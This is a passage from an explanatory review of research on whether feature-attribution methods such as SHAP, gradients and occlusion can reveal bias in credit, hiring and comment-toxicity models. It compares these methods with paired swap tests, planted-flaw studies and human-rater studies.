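They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. To get reference answers for checking the explanations, they moved a feature up and down by 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was comparable to guessing on images. They left categorical features out of the tabular tests, so the results don't show how well the methods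 handle sex or race.

### A score of zero for a characteristic that the model uses

A sex field coded as 0 or 1 also falls outside the theorem, because it can't vary over an interval. The same failure can still occur if two such inputs interact. The lender's model A subtracted a point for group membership (*a*), and model B subtracted a point for the postcode (*z*). Here is a third:

- Model C: score = income + *a* − 2 × *a* × *z*

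Under model C, belonging to group 1 adds a point in postcode 0 and subtracts one in postcode 1. Take an applicant with *a* = 1 and *z* = 1, and a baseline with the same income but *a* = 0 and *z* = 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give 0 for group and −1 for postcode, which are also the correct attributions under model B. Changing her group would make no difference under model B but would raise her score by a point under model C. An auditor who took the zero to mean that the model ignores group would wrongly clear the lender using model C.

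Running the model twice, once for each value of *a*, answers the question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct queries like this, although a feature with many possible values needs more of them. They assume that the output never changes faster than the inputs and ask whether a 5% change in a feature can change the output by 1%. By their formula, five random queries would detect this 92% of the time for a single feature. For ten features that may act in combination, they estimate that it would take about 20,000 queries to detect it more than 90% of the time.

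A plain gradient always gives the correct effect of a change in a feature, but only if the change is small enough. For the 60-year-old, the gradient is 1 under f and −1 under g. Under model C, the gradient for group is also −1. This matches how much membership lowered the model's output for the applicant, but only because the formula is linear in *a*.

### When two inputs always agree

Suppose that everyone in group 1 lives in postcode 1 and everyone in group 0 lives in postcode 0, so *a* = *z* in all the data. The lender's model could then put a weight of −1 on group alone, −1 on postcode alone, or −0.5 on each. Each applicant gets the same score under all three, but a correct attribution would assign the effect to group in the first case, postcode in the second and both equally in the third. All three sets of weights fit the lender's records equally well, so which one the model ends up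 with may depend on the random numbers used in training.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (2025) proves a related result. If known facts about the world make one input a proxy for a protected attribute, one can construct two decision procedures that agree on every case those facts allow, with one of the procedures counting as biased under the paper's definition.

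Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, drew out the consequences for rankings of features. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the larger score in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties. (Completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is unrelated.)

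Caraker and colleagues proved, and checked by computer, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (strongly correlated) and different training runs can rely more on different features. Suppose one run relies more on group and another more on postcode. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say group above postcode. If the ranking is also stable, it must keep that order for both runs, so it is unfaithful to the run that relied more on postcode.

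When two features are interchangeable, retraining the model reverses their order of importance half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The more correlated two features are, the more their true effects must differ to prevent reversals. In one set of simulations, a difference of 0.2 eliminated reversals at a correlation of 0.5, but at 0.95 even a difference of 1.0 left 27% of rankings reversed. The exact threshold is uncertain, because at a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, 48% of rankings reversed in that set and none did in a finer one.

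Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are "provably unreliable" under collinearity. If a proxy and a permitted feature are strongly correlated and about equally important, an audit of one model has a 50% chance of flagging the proxy, and audits of two separately trained models will give different results half the time.

This conclusion is too strong for an audit of a deployed model. If the model that rejected an applicant had weights of −1 and 0, it did use her group, even though another training run would have used her postcode. Two auditors who apply the same method and settings to that model will get the same ranking, apart from any sampling error. The theorem is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to generalise from one model to the employer's next one, or whose vendor supplies a retrained copy instead of the model that made the decisions.

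As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting collinear features as tied. If retraining produced models that penalise group as often as models that penalise postcode, the average would attribute half of the penalty to each feature. That would describe the lender's training procedure fairly, but it would be wrong for a deployed model that penalises only group.

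Even when formulas give every applicant the same score, the auditor can tell them apart by running the model on an invented applicant from group 1 in postcode 0. The difference will matter if a real person from group 1 moves there, because the model will keep penalising her if it uses group but will stop if it uses the postcode.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP

To compute a SHAP score, the software works out what the model would output if some of the features were missing. The two main versions of SHAP fill in the missing values differently. Marginal (or interventional) SHAP draws them from the whole population. Conditional (or observational) SHAP draws them only from people who share the known features. If the only known feature is that an applicant lives in postcode 1, and *a* = *z* in all the data, marginal SHAP uses both groups and conditional SHAP uses only group 1.

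The table shows the results for an applicant with *a* = 1 and *z* = 1, when half the population belongs to each group and income is unrelated to either input.

| Part of the score from *a* and *z* | Effect of her group alone | Marginal SHAP (group, postcode) | Conditional SHAP (group, postcode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −*a* (model A) | −1 | −0.5, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| −*z* (model B) | 0 | 0, −0.5 | −0.25, −0.25 |
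| −0.5*a* − 0.5*z* | −0.5 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| *a* − 2*az* (model C) | −1 | 0, −0.5 | −0.25, −0.25 |

The scores in each cell add up to −0.5 because SHAP compares the applicant with the population average, and the average person loses half a point. Conditional SHAP gives the same scores for all four models. It even gives group a negative score under model B, which doesn't use group. Marginal SHAP separates the first three models but can't distinguish model C from model B.

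This doesn't require perfect correlation. With the original figures, where 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 live in postcode 1, conditional SHAP for model B would assign −0.2 to her group and −0.3 to her postcode.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes the marginal version as "true to the model" and the conditional version as "true to the data". According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), conditional SHAP can reveal hidden dependencies because it shares credit among correlated features. That could alert an auditor to the link between postcode and group, but a conditional score is not good evidence of whether a lender used group directly.

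An audit report therefore has to specify which version of SHAP the audit used. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions that differ in their assumptions about missing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

Even if the report names the version, a score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives examples of functions that clearly depend on a feature whose marginal SHAP score is zero for every record in the data. This is possible because marginal SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that never occur, and those outputs can cancel the feature's real effect. Similarly, Model C's marginal score for group is zero for every real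 applicant, although changing any applicant's group alone would change the model's output.

Their remedy is to shuffle each column separately before computing the scores. This creates the missing combinations, such as group 1 applicants in postcode 0. With model C, the score for group then becomes 0.25 or −0.25 in every file. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if a feature's score is zero on all such combinations, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature for any of them. They also proved that a small average score guarantees a small effect on the output, even with the approximate scores KernelSHAP produces. An auditor who can run the model could use this test to support a finding that the model doesn't use group directly.

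Such a finding would not rule out a group disparity. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a feature x is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the protected attribute equals x². If the model's score is simply x, both versions of SHAP give the protected attribute zero for everyone. The two groups have the same average score, but with a cut-off of 1.5, half of one group would pass and nobody in the other would.

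### Recoding age or race

The score for a protected attribute also depends on how the data represent it. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP weight of 0.99. When the researchers replaced exact ages with 12 equal ranges, without changing the model or the explainer, the weight fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place.

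In other experiments, they trained a new model on the recoded data each time, and age moved by up to 20 places in some people's rankings. These results are less troubling for attributions, because a model that sees only broad age ranges may really rely less on age. The experiments with a fixed model show how an employer could make age look less important without changing how it treats anyone.

Hwang and colleagues tested that scenario by searching for the age ranges that pushed age as far down the ranking as possible. They required the resulting explanations to match the model's original decisions at least as often as explanations based on equal age ranges did. Even when age fell far down the ranking, at least 88% of explanations still matched the original decision. On a second dataset, about public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance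 of race close to zero, and 98% of explanations still matched.

This check can't catch the manipulation because it tests only whether the scores add up to the right decision. An explanation can still pass after someone has moved credit from age to occupation. A better safeguard is for the auditor to obtain the raw records and the code that prepares them, then compute the scores on the inputs the deployed model receives.

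An auditor can also accidentally make race look unimportant. Software often turns one race field into several yes-or-no columns, such as "White" and "Black", and SHAP scores each column separately. Each column might rank well below income even if their combined score exceeded income's. Hwang and colleagues added the columns' scores to get a total for race.

### Effects that pass through other inputs

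Suppose a hiring model's only input is years of experience, and women in the applicant pool have less experience because earlier employers discriminated against them. A correct attribution will assign women's lower scores entirely to experience. It can't show how sex affected the outcome, because the discrimination happened before the data reached the model.

In *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, Hansen and Loftus (2023) simulated a similar case with 2,000 job seekers. Age and gender affected whether people applied, how much experience they had and whether they got an interview. Only 23% of one gender applied, compared with 63% of the other. Among applicants, the chance of an interview rose with age for one gender and fell with age for the other.

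Hansen and Loftus examined the resulting models with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one input varies. A model that used only experience had no gender input to plot. For a model that also used age and gender, they plotted each gender separately, because a single plot for age would have averaged an increase for one gender with a decrease for the other. They did not test SHAP, but it also scores only the inputs a model receives.

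With a causal model of how the inputs affect each other, an auditor can estimate how much of an input's effect is direct and how much passes through other inputs. In *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023), Loftus, Bynum and Hansen give an example in which parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S. Without random noise, F = 2P³ and S = F − P². If P rises from 0.5 to 1 and funding stays fixed, salary falls by 0.75. If funding changes with income, salary rises by 1.

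They proved that ordinary partial dependence plots show only the direct effect, with the other inputs held fixed. In the hiring model, the auditor could use their method to trace how changing an applicant's sex would alter experience and, in turn, the score. The result is only as accurate as the assumed causal model, and employers and rejected applicants will probably disagree about why women have less experience.

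The effects a model learns can also differ from the real effects on salaries. In the same example, a random forest's predictions increased with parental income when funding was held fixed, although the true direct effect was negative. An auditor who treats an explanation of the model as evidence about society could therefore get the direction of an effect wrong.

### Simple models and grouped features

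An auditor who knows what kind of model the employer uses can rule out some of these failures. An additive model computes its score by summing a separate function of each input, so it can't contain an interaction like the one in model C. Marginal SHAP then recovers each input's contribution exactly, relative to that contribution's average. The auditor still has to check whether the inputs are proxies.

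Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, worked out how simple a model must be for explanations to tell us more about it. They start from the set of all functions that the model could be, given its type and its output for one person. An explanation is informative if it leaves a less complex set, where complexity means how well the set's functions can fit random labels. By this definition:

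- Gradients are informative for linear models and for functions whose slopes are limited in size and change slowly, but not for differentiable functions in general.
- SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth, or for additive models built from them.

A small wiggle in a function can make its gradient useless. The function x + 0.001 × sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. If a model's score depended on age in this way, the gradient at one applicant's age wouldn't help predict how the model treats someone a month older.

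Marginal SHAP can be exact for an additive model and still be uninformative in this sense. It correctly gives the contribution of one applicant's age but does not show how the model treats other ages. That may be enough to investigate one person's complaint, but not to establish how an employer treats older applicants in general. Günther and colleagues doubt that current explanations of single decisions would satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act unless the provider also discloses something about how simple the model is or shows that the explanation holds for similar cases.

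If the model is too complex for this, the auditor can still treat correlated features as one group. For all four models in the SHAP table, changing *a* and *z* together from 1 to 0 raises the applicant's score by one point, and the marginal SHAP scores for the two inputs add up to −0.5. These totals don't depend on which of the four formulas the training run produced. Group totals are also useful when a proxy consists of many inputs. Ten features that each lower an applicant's score by 0.1 points might all rank below income, although together they lower it by a full point.

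*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies this approach to individual decisions. It divides the inputs into protected proxies and legitimate qualifications, then changes all the proxies together. In its evaluation, attribution size alone did not identify which decisions had changed.

The grouped result shows how much group and postcode together counted against the applicant, so it can't show whether the model used her group directly. For that, the auditor has to change the two inputs separately. The auditor also has to decide which inputs to combine. In Hansen and Loftus's simulation, experience carries information about gender, but it may also be a legitimate qualification. If the auditor counts it as a proxy, the total will include differences that the employer may be entitled to consider. Otherwise, the total will miss any earlier discrimination reflected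 in experience.

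## Do attributions find biased predictions when bias is measured independently?

The theorems about proxies prove that attributions can mislead an auditor, but not that they usually do on models trained for real tasks. To find out how often this happens, researchers need predictions whose bias they have measured some other way. They can swap the group named in an input and record how the output changes, or build a flaw into a model and check whether the heat-maps reveal it.

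### Comments with the groups swapped

Wang and colleagues applied the swapping approach to models that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They drew comments from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and kept those that mentioned a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments with slurs, because a slur is a fair reason to call a comment toxic.

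They trained two of their five models, the small transformers BERT and RoBERTa, for the task. They simply asked the other three, the chat models Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whether each comment was toxic.

For each comment x, they measured individual unfairness:

IU(x) = |p(x) − average of p(x′) over the swapped versions x′|

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the label it predicted for the original comment. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 70% chance of being toxic. If the chance is 50% when the same comment is changed to be about Christians and 60% when it is changed to be about Jews, the average for the swapped versions is 55%, so the individual unfairness is 15 percentage points.

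The average can hide bias when there are more than two groups. If the original scored 70% and the swapped versions scored 50% and 90%, their average would be 70% and the individual unfairness would be zero, although each swap moves the output by 20 points. This can't happen with race or gender in these experiments, since each has only two groups.

To get one attribution score per comment, they used what they call sensitive token reliance:

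reliance(x) = aₖ, where k is the sensitive token with the largest |aₖ|

If a comment's two sensitive tokens score +0.04 and −0.09, its reliance is −0.09. The researchers computed this with 16 variants of attribution:

- attention weights, in three forms
- gradients, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, each with a signed mean and an L2 norm
- occlusion, with and without its sign
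- KernelSHAP
- DecompX, for BERT and RoBERTa only, which tracks each input word's contribution through the layers of a transformer
- Progressive Inference, for the chat models only

LRP was not among them, so the results are no direct evidence for or against it.

Finally, they correlated reliance with individual unfairness across the comments, separately for each group and each predicted label, and averaged the absolute values of the correlations. A result of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation between the reliance scores and unfairness, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

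### Which scores tracked unfairness

The table shows the results for race on Civil Comments for nine of the variants. It also gives each method's comprehensiveness, which is how many percentage points the output falls when the tester masks the top-ranked words.

| Method | BERT, correlation | BERT, comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B, correlation | Qwen3-4B, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22.48 |
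| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.27 | 20.05 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 4.50 | 0.14 | 10.34 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 4.81 | 0.25 | 12.33 |
| Gradients, L2 | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 | 12.30 |
| Integrated gradients, signed mean | 0.45 | 10.68 | 0.04 | 14.21 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | – | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 11.49 |
| Gradients, signed mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 |

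On BERT, the occlusion, attention and L2 scores for reliance correlated with unfairness at roughly 0.5 to 0.66. At 0.66, reliance accounts for about 44% of the variation in unfairness. On Qwen3-4B, the highest correlation was only 0.32, or about 10% of the variation. KernelSHAP's correlation was 0.02, roughly what random scores would produce.

Most signed means did much worse than the L2 norms of the same scores. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting each word's direction right. Signed scores are also at a disadvantage because the measure they are compared with, individual unfairness, has no sign. Suppose the group words change four comments' outputs by −2, −1, +1 and +2 points, and a method's scores match those changes exactly. The unfairness values are 2, 1, 1 and 2, so their correlation with the scores is zero even though the scores are correct. But this disadvantage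 can't be the full explanation, because signed occlusion did almost as well as its absolute values.

Occlusion and L2 scores also did well on RoBERTa, on the Jigsaw comments, and on 1,000 tweets about men or women that the chat models classified by sentiment. None of these tasks involves hiring, lending or sentencing. An online comment is usually short and may be mainly about the group it names, whereas a résumé may contain "women's" only once in several hundred words.

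### Faithful methods were not the best detectors

Wang and colleagues saw no clear relation between a method's comprehensiveness, which measures faithfulness, and its correlation with unfairness. DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness on BERT, at 16.08, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 4.50 and a correlation of 0.62. Wang and colleagues advise against using faithfulness scores to choose a method for bias detection.

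That advice fits BERT, where comprehensiveness and bias detection correlate at only about 0.2 across the 15 methods tested. On Qwen3-4B, the correlation is about 0.5. With so few methods, this could still be chance, but "no relation" is a little too strong a claim for that model.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. Comprehensiveness depends on how a method ranks all the words in a comment, whereas bias detection depends only on the scores of the sensitive words. Comprehensiveness also measures the effect of masking words, whereas individual unfairness measures the effect of replacing sensitive words with words for another group.

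The difference between masking and replacing a word matters even when the attribution method is accurate. Suppose a model gives a comment that mentions Black people a 30% chance of being toxic. The chance is also 30% if the comment mentions white people instead, and 10% if the word is masked. Occlusion correctly attributes 20 points to "Black", but the individual unfairness is zero because the model gives both versions the same score. An auditor who read the 20 points as bias against Black people would be wrong, even though the attribution was faithful.

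### Choosing the fairest model

An employer choosing between vendors needs to compare models rather than individual predictions. Wang and colleagues tested whether attributions can be used for this, with seven versions of each small model and four of each chat model, most of which had been through some form of debiasing. They ranked the versions by average absolute reliance across 200 or 500 validation comments, then checked the ranking against average individual unfairness on the test comments.

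No attribution method consistently did as well as directly measuring individual unfairness on the same validation comments. On Qwen3-4B, the direct measurement ranked the four versions correctly. Four versions is a small sample, but the direct measurement was also better than the attribution methods at identifying the fairest model.

A score can rank comments well within each model and still mislead when used to compare models, because its scale may change from one model to another. Suppose three comments have individual unfairness of 1, 2 and 3 points under both model X and model Y. If a method gives them scores of 1, 2 and 3 under X and 10, 20 and 30 under Y, it tracks unfairness perfectly within each model, but the average scores make Y look ten times as biased as X. Wang and colleagues suspect that debiasing changes the attributions in a similar way.

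Attributions did no better than chance at predicting group disparities in accuracy and error rates. The gaps measured on the validation comments did no better either, so these disparities may simply be hard to estimate from a few hundred examples.

Individual unfairness and group disparities can also move in opposite directions. One debiasing technique, counterfactual data augmentation, trains the model on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped. On BERT, it cut average individual unfairness for race from 3.17 points to 0.50. But the gap in false positives between comments about Black and white people grew from 0.50 to 5.88 points, and the gap in false negatives grew from 10.04 to 18.45 points. An auditor investigating disparate impact with an attribution that tracked individual unfairness perfectly would have seen an improvement and missed the larger gaps.

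### Models trained to keep their attributions low

Wang and colleagues also used attributions to reduce bias, by adding a penalty during training:

L = L_task + α × L_debias

L_task measures the model's errors on the task, L_debias is its average reliance on sensitive tokens, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Adding the penalty narrowed the gap in false negatives between groups for all three kinds of bias, often with little loss of accuracy.

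Such training could mislead an auditor, because a model might learn to keep its attributions low without becoming any fairer. The researchers repeated the detection test on versions of BERT trained this way to reduce race bias. Occlusion and most L2 scores still tracked unfairness about as well as before. Attention weights did considerably worse, especially when training had penalized attention itself. Integrated gradients also got worse when training had penalized gradients.

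An auditor should therefore ask which kind of attribution a vendor used in training, and use a different kind for the audit. Wang and colleagues were trying to make their models fairer, but Popoola and Sheppard warn that attributions can also be made to understate a model's reliance on a protected attribute.

### Attributions against language models as judges

Wang and colleagues also tested the easier method of asking a language model whether a prediction was biased. Qwen3-4B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B each judged about 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments about race. In one version, the researchers asked the judge whether stereotypes or biases had influenced the prediction. In the other, the judge picked the five words that mattered most, and the researchers flagged the prediction if any of them was a sensitive word. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with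 the highest L2 gradient scores on sensitive tokens.

| Method | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged | Share of all unfairness in flagged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 | under 1% |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 70% |
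| Gradients, L2 | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 98% |

When Qwen3-4B had to answer yes or no, the few predictions it flagged were much fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better but still missed most of the unfairness. Much stronger models now exist and may be better judges.

The gradient result is the best evidence so far that attributions can be useful for triage. An auditor who checked only the flagged half would find nearly all the unfairness. This seems surprising, because the score's correlation with unfairness was only 0.32 on the same model.

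One possible explanation is that the gradients mostly pick out predictions on which the model is undecided. For those predictions, gradients of the probability are larger for every word, including "the". A swap also changes the probability more. Shifting the logit by 0.2 changes the probability by about 5 points if the model is at 50%, but by only about 0.2 points at 99%. If this explanation is right, an auditor could get much of the benefit by sorting the predictions by how close they are to 50%, without computing any attributions.

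### What do the scores add to a swap?

All these results depend on a list of sensitive words, because the auditor needs it to know which scores to look up. But an auditor who has the list and can run the model can also swap the words and measure individual unfairness directly, instead of relying on attribution scores that at best correlate with it at 0.3 or 0.6.

Attributions don't save much computing time over a paired test either. On Qwen3-4B, gradients took about 0.24 seconds per comment and occlusion 4.2 seconds. Integrated gradients took 1.8 seconds and needed two large graphics processors. Extracting the attention weights, which takes a single run of the model, took 0.11 seconds. A paired test with two groups needs two runs, so it should take about as long as gradients.

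The word list doesn't need to be complete, at least for gender. When Wang and colleagues looked up scores only for "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", bias detection worked almost as well, although they still measured unfairness with the full list of 222 words per gender. Pronouns are common in comments about people, but such a short list may not work for résumés, which rarely contain pronouns and may reveal an applicant's race only through a name or a club.

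The case for using attributions is stronger when swapping takes human work. A program can replace "she" with "he", but someone may have to choose a male counterpart for a women's college or rewrite a paragraph about maternity leave. If gradients could reliably identify half the files as low risk, that person would have half as much to rewrite.

Attributions could also help by revealing a word that nobody had thought to list. Wang and colleagues' detection experiments can't show whether this works, because they covered only words already on the list. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that hate-speech models are biased against African American English. A dialect is spread over a whole comment, so a list of group names would miss it.

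### Planted flaws

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal flaws that the user doesn't know about. They took three datasets, of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, added a misleading cue to one class of images in each, and trained image models on them. For example, they put a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. The other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

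To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as flawed if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the class associated with the cue. They counted a model as clean if it moved fewer than 10% of the images for every cue. Here too, the independent evidence of the flaw came from changing inputs and watching the outputs.

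They then compared heat-maps using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity used in the randomization tests. The ideal map for a flawed model on a tagged image would highlight only the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradients, hands | Integrated gradients, hands | Gradients, dogs | Integrated gradients, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
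| Clean model on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Flawed and clean models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The maps highlighted the tag for flawed models, but also for clean models, whose predictions did not depend on it. With the dog photographs, the clean model's gradient maps were even closer to the ideal map than the flawed model's were, so anyone using them to look for the flaw would have picked the wrong model. In the same way, a heat map could highlight "women's" on a résumé for an auditor even though the employer's model doesn't use the word.

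The last row of the table represents the situation of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer to the problem. The maps of the two models did differ, since similarities of about 0.4 are weak by their own rule of thumb, but an engineer with only the flawed model couldn't make that comparison.

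This test is also harder than many audits. A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, just as a heat-map of a résumé that doesn't mention women's rugby can't show a penalty for it. But an auditor investigating a complaint starts with the rejected applicant's own résumé, which would normally contain the cue.

The blurred background is more worrying because the maps did not reliably show that models relied on it, even when the image contained the blur and the researchers knew to look for it. A writing style or dialect may pose the same problem in text, since neither is confined to a single word.

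*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown flaws, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar study of text classifiers, in which Bastings and colleagues (2021) found that a method's success depends on the task and the kind of cue.

### When people read the heat-maps

An audit also depends on whether people can interpret the scores correctly. Wang and colleagues gave six annotators 48 comments about race, half with predictions from BERT and half with predictions from Qwen3-4B. The annotators saw heatmaps from several methods and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes. The researchers correlated these ratings with individual unfairness.

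| Method | Correlation of ratings with unfairness | Ease of interpretation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention weights | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Input times gradient, signed mean | −0.08 | 2.4 |

The annotators found the L2 version of input times gradient easiest to interpret, and four of the six said that maps without signs helped them more. But the ratings they gave using the L2 version were only weakly related to actual unfairness, even though the same scores had done well in the automatic test.

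With only 48 comments, small differences between methods could be due to chance. The annotators always saw heat-maps when they rated bias, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done by reading the comments alone.

Adebayo and colleagues ran a larger study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Some were warned that the model might rely on misleading cues. Without explanations, the median rating for the flawed model was 4, whether or not people had been warned. With SmoothGrad heat-maps it was 3, so people became more cautious but did not reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names in advance.

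TCAV's success fits the rest of the evidence because TCAV, like a paired test, requires the user to suspect a bias and test for it.

A study of hospital clinicians suggests that professional expertise may not solve the problem. Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases, as McKnight's Senior Living reported. Each clinician saw three predictions from a standard AI model and three from a systematically biased one. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), accuracy rose by 4.4% when clinicians saw the standard predictions with explanations and fell by 11.3% when they saw the biased predictions. Explanations did not reduce the harm from the biased predictions.

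The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations did highlight irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An auditor looking for bias might have paid more attention to such a highlight than the clinicians, whose task was to diagnose patients.

Explanations can also lead people to override the wrong predictions. Goyal and colleagues, who ran the loan experiment with women's colleges, describe a study by Schoeffer and colleagues in which highlighting protected features made people think a model was less fair and override more of its predictions. Some of these overrides made the combined decisions of the people and the model less fair. Goyal and colleagues also describe a study in which people who had seen explanations from a biased model kept making less fair decisions after the researchers took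 the model away.

### Explanations that work better for some groups

An average test score can hide that a method explains predictions about some groups less accurately. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* for methods, such as LIME, that imitate a complex model with a simpler one. They measured fidelity, which is how often the simple model's decision matched the original's, on data about income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending.

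The largest gap was for a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar exam, where LIME's fidelity for the racial group with the least faithful explanations was 21.4 percentage points below the overall average. On the reoffending data, the largest gap was 0.9 points. The group with the least accurate explanations was not always the smallest.

They also proved that such gaps can misrepresent a group disparity. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, a gap of 20 points, while the simple model approves 60% and 50%. The simple model's average error is zero for group 0 and +10 points for group 1, so it shows a gap of only 10 points. In general, the error in the gap equals the difference between the two groups' average errors. An auditor can avoid the problem by computing approval rates directly from the lender's model, which is also easier.

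SHAP had no fidelity gap in these tests when it used all the features. But its scores add up to the model's output by design, so the lack of a gap doesn't show that the right features got the credit. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used a stricter test for neural networks, adding noise to the features a method ranked as unimportant and checking whether the prediction changed. Across this and other measures of explanation quality, differences between groups were more likely with complex models, and SHAP and integrated gradients were among the methods most prone to them.

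*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to language models. It applied six attribution methods to five models and scored the explanations for faithfulness, stability and simplicity. The texts included pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, and defendants' records from the COMPAS dataset written out as text. The scores differed between male and female texts by a statistically significant amount in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and training run. In 54.8% of all combinations, the difference also exceeded a common threshold for a small effect.

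Biased training data can't fully explain this. Dhaini and colleagues trained two models from scratch on the balanced sentence pairs alone, and more than 80% of those runs still showed a difference.

But these measures can differ between groups even when the explanations are equally good. Suppose a model is 99% sure of its answer for a sentence about a man and 70% sure for the same sentence about a woman. If deleting the highlighted word brings both down to 50%, comprehensiveness is 0.49 for the man and 0.20 for the woman, even though the highlight is correct both times. Dhaini and colleagues found that for a given model, different methods often favoured the same gender on the faithfulness measures, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the model.

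The disadvantaged groups may also be ones that nobody thought to check. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined an AI system that rates surgeons' skills. The system's explanations for its needle-handling ratings were less reliable for surgeons operating on larger prostates, scoring about 0.47 against 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

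An auditor who tests a method against paired swaps should therefore report results separately for each group. If the scores track unfairness well on men's résumés but poorly on women's, using them to choose which decisions to review would miss more of the biased decisions about women.

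## Can attributions show why a model makes a moral judgment?

If a paired test shows that the word "women's" lowers an applicant's score, the auditor has little need to know what the model has learned to associate with the word. Moral judgments are harder to investigate because the auditor usually wants to know which consideration, rather than which word, influenced the model's judgment.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". Suppose the model prefers "wrong" to "justified", and a heat-map colours "stealing" dark red. If the map is faithful, the word pushed the model towards "wrong". But the model could be responding to the harm theft causes, to the breaking of a rule, or just to a word that often appears near words of blame.

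Imagine three models, each of which condemns an act for only one of these things:

| Act | Condemns harm | Condemns rule-breaking | Condemns the word "stealing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing medicine for a dying child | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Taking medicine for a dying child without paying | Wrong | Wrong | Fine |
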